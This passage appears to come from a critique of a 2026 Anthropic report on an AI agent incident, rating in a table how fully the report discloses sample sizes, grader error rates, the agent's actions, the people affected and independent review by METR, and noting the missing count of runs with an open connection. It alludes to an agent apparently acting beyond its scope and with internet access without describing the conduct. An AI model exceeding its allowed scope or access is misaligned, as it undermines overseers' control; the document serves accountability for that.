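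| How many samples each experiment used | Partly present. Several results, including those for the scope reminder, come without a sample size. |
| How often the graders were wrong | Missing. Staff read the flagged outputs, but Anthropic gives no error rates. |
| What the agent did, separately from why | Present, with the limits of each method. |
| Who was affected, and what ended each run | Present. |
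| Who can check the account, and who can redact their findings | Partly present. Anthropic describes METR's access but not its own power over what METR publishes. |

By this standard, it is one of the better reports of 2026. Its most serious gap is that it doesn't give the number of runs with an open connection. Anthropic may be able to supply at least a rough figure, since the first stage of its wider scan looked for signs of internet access.
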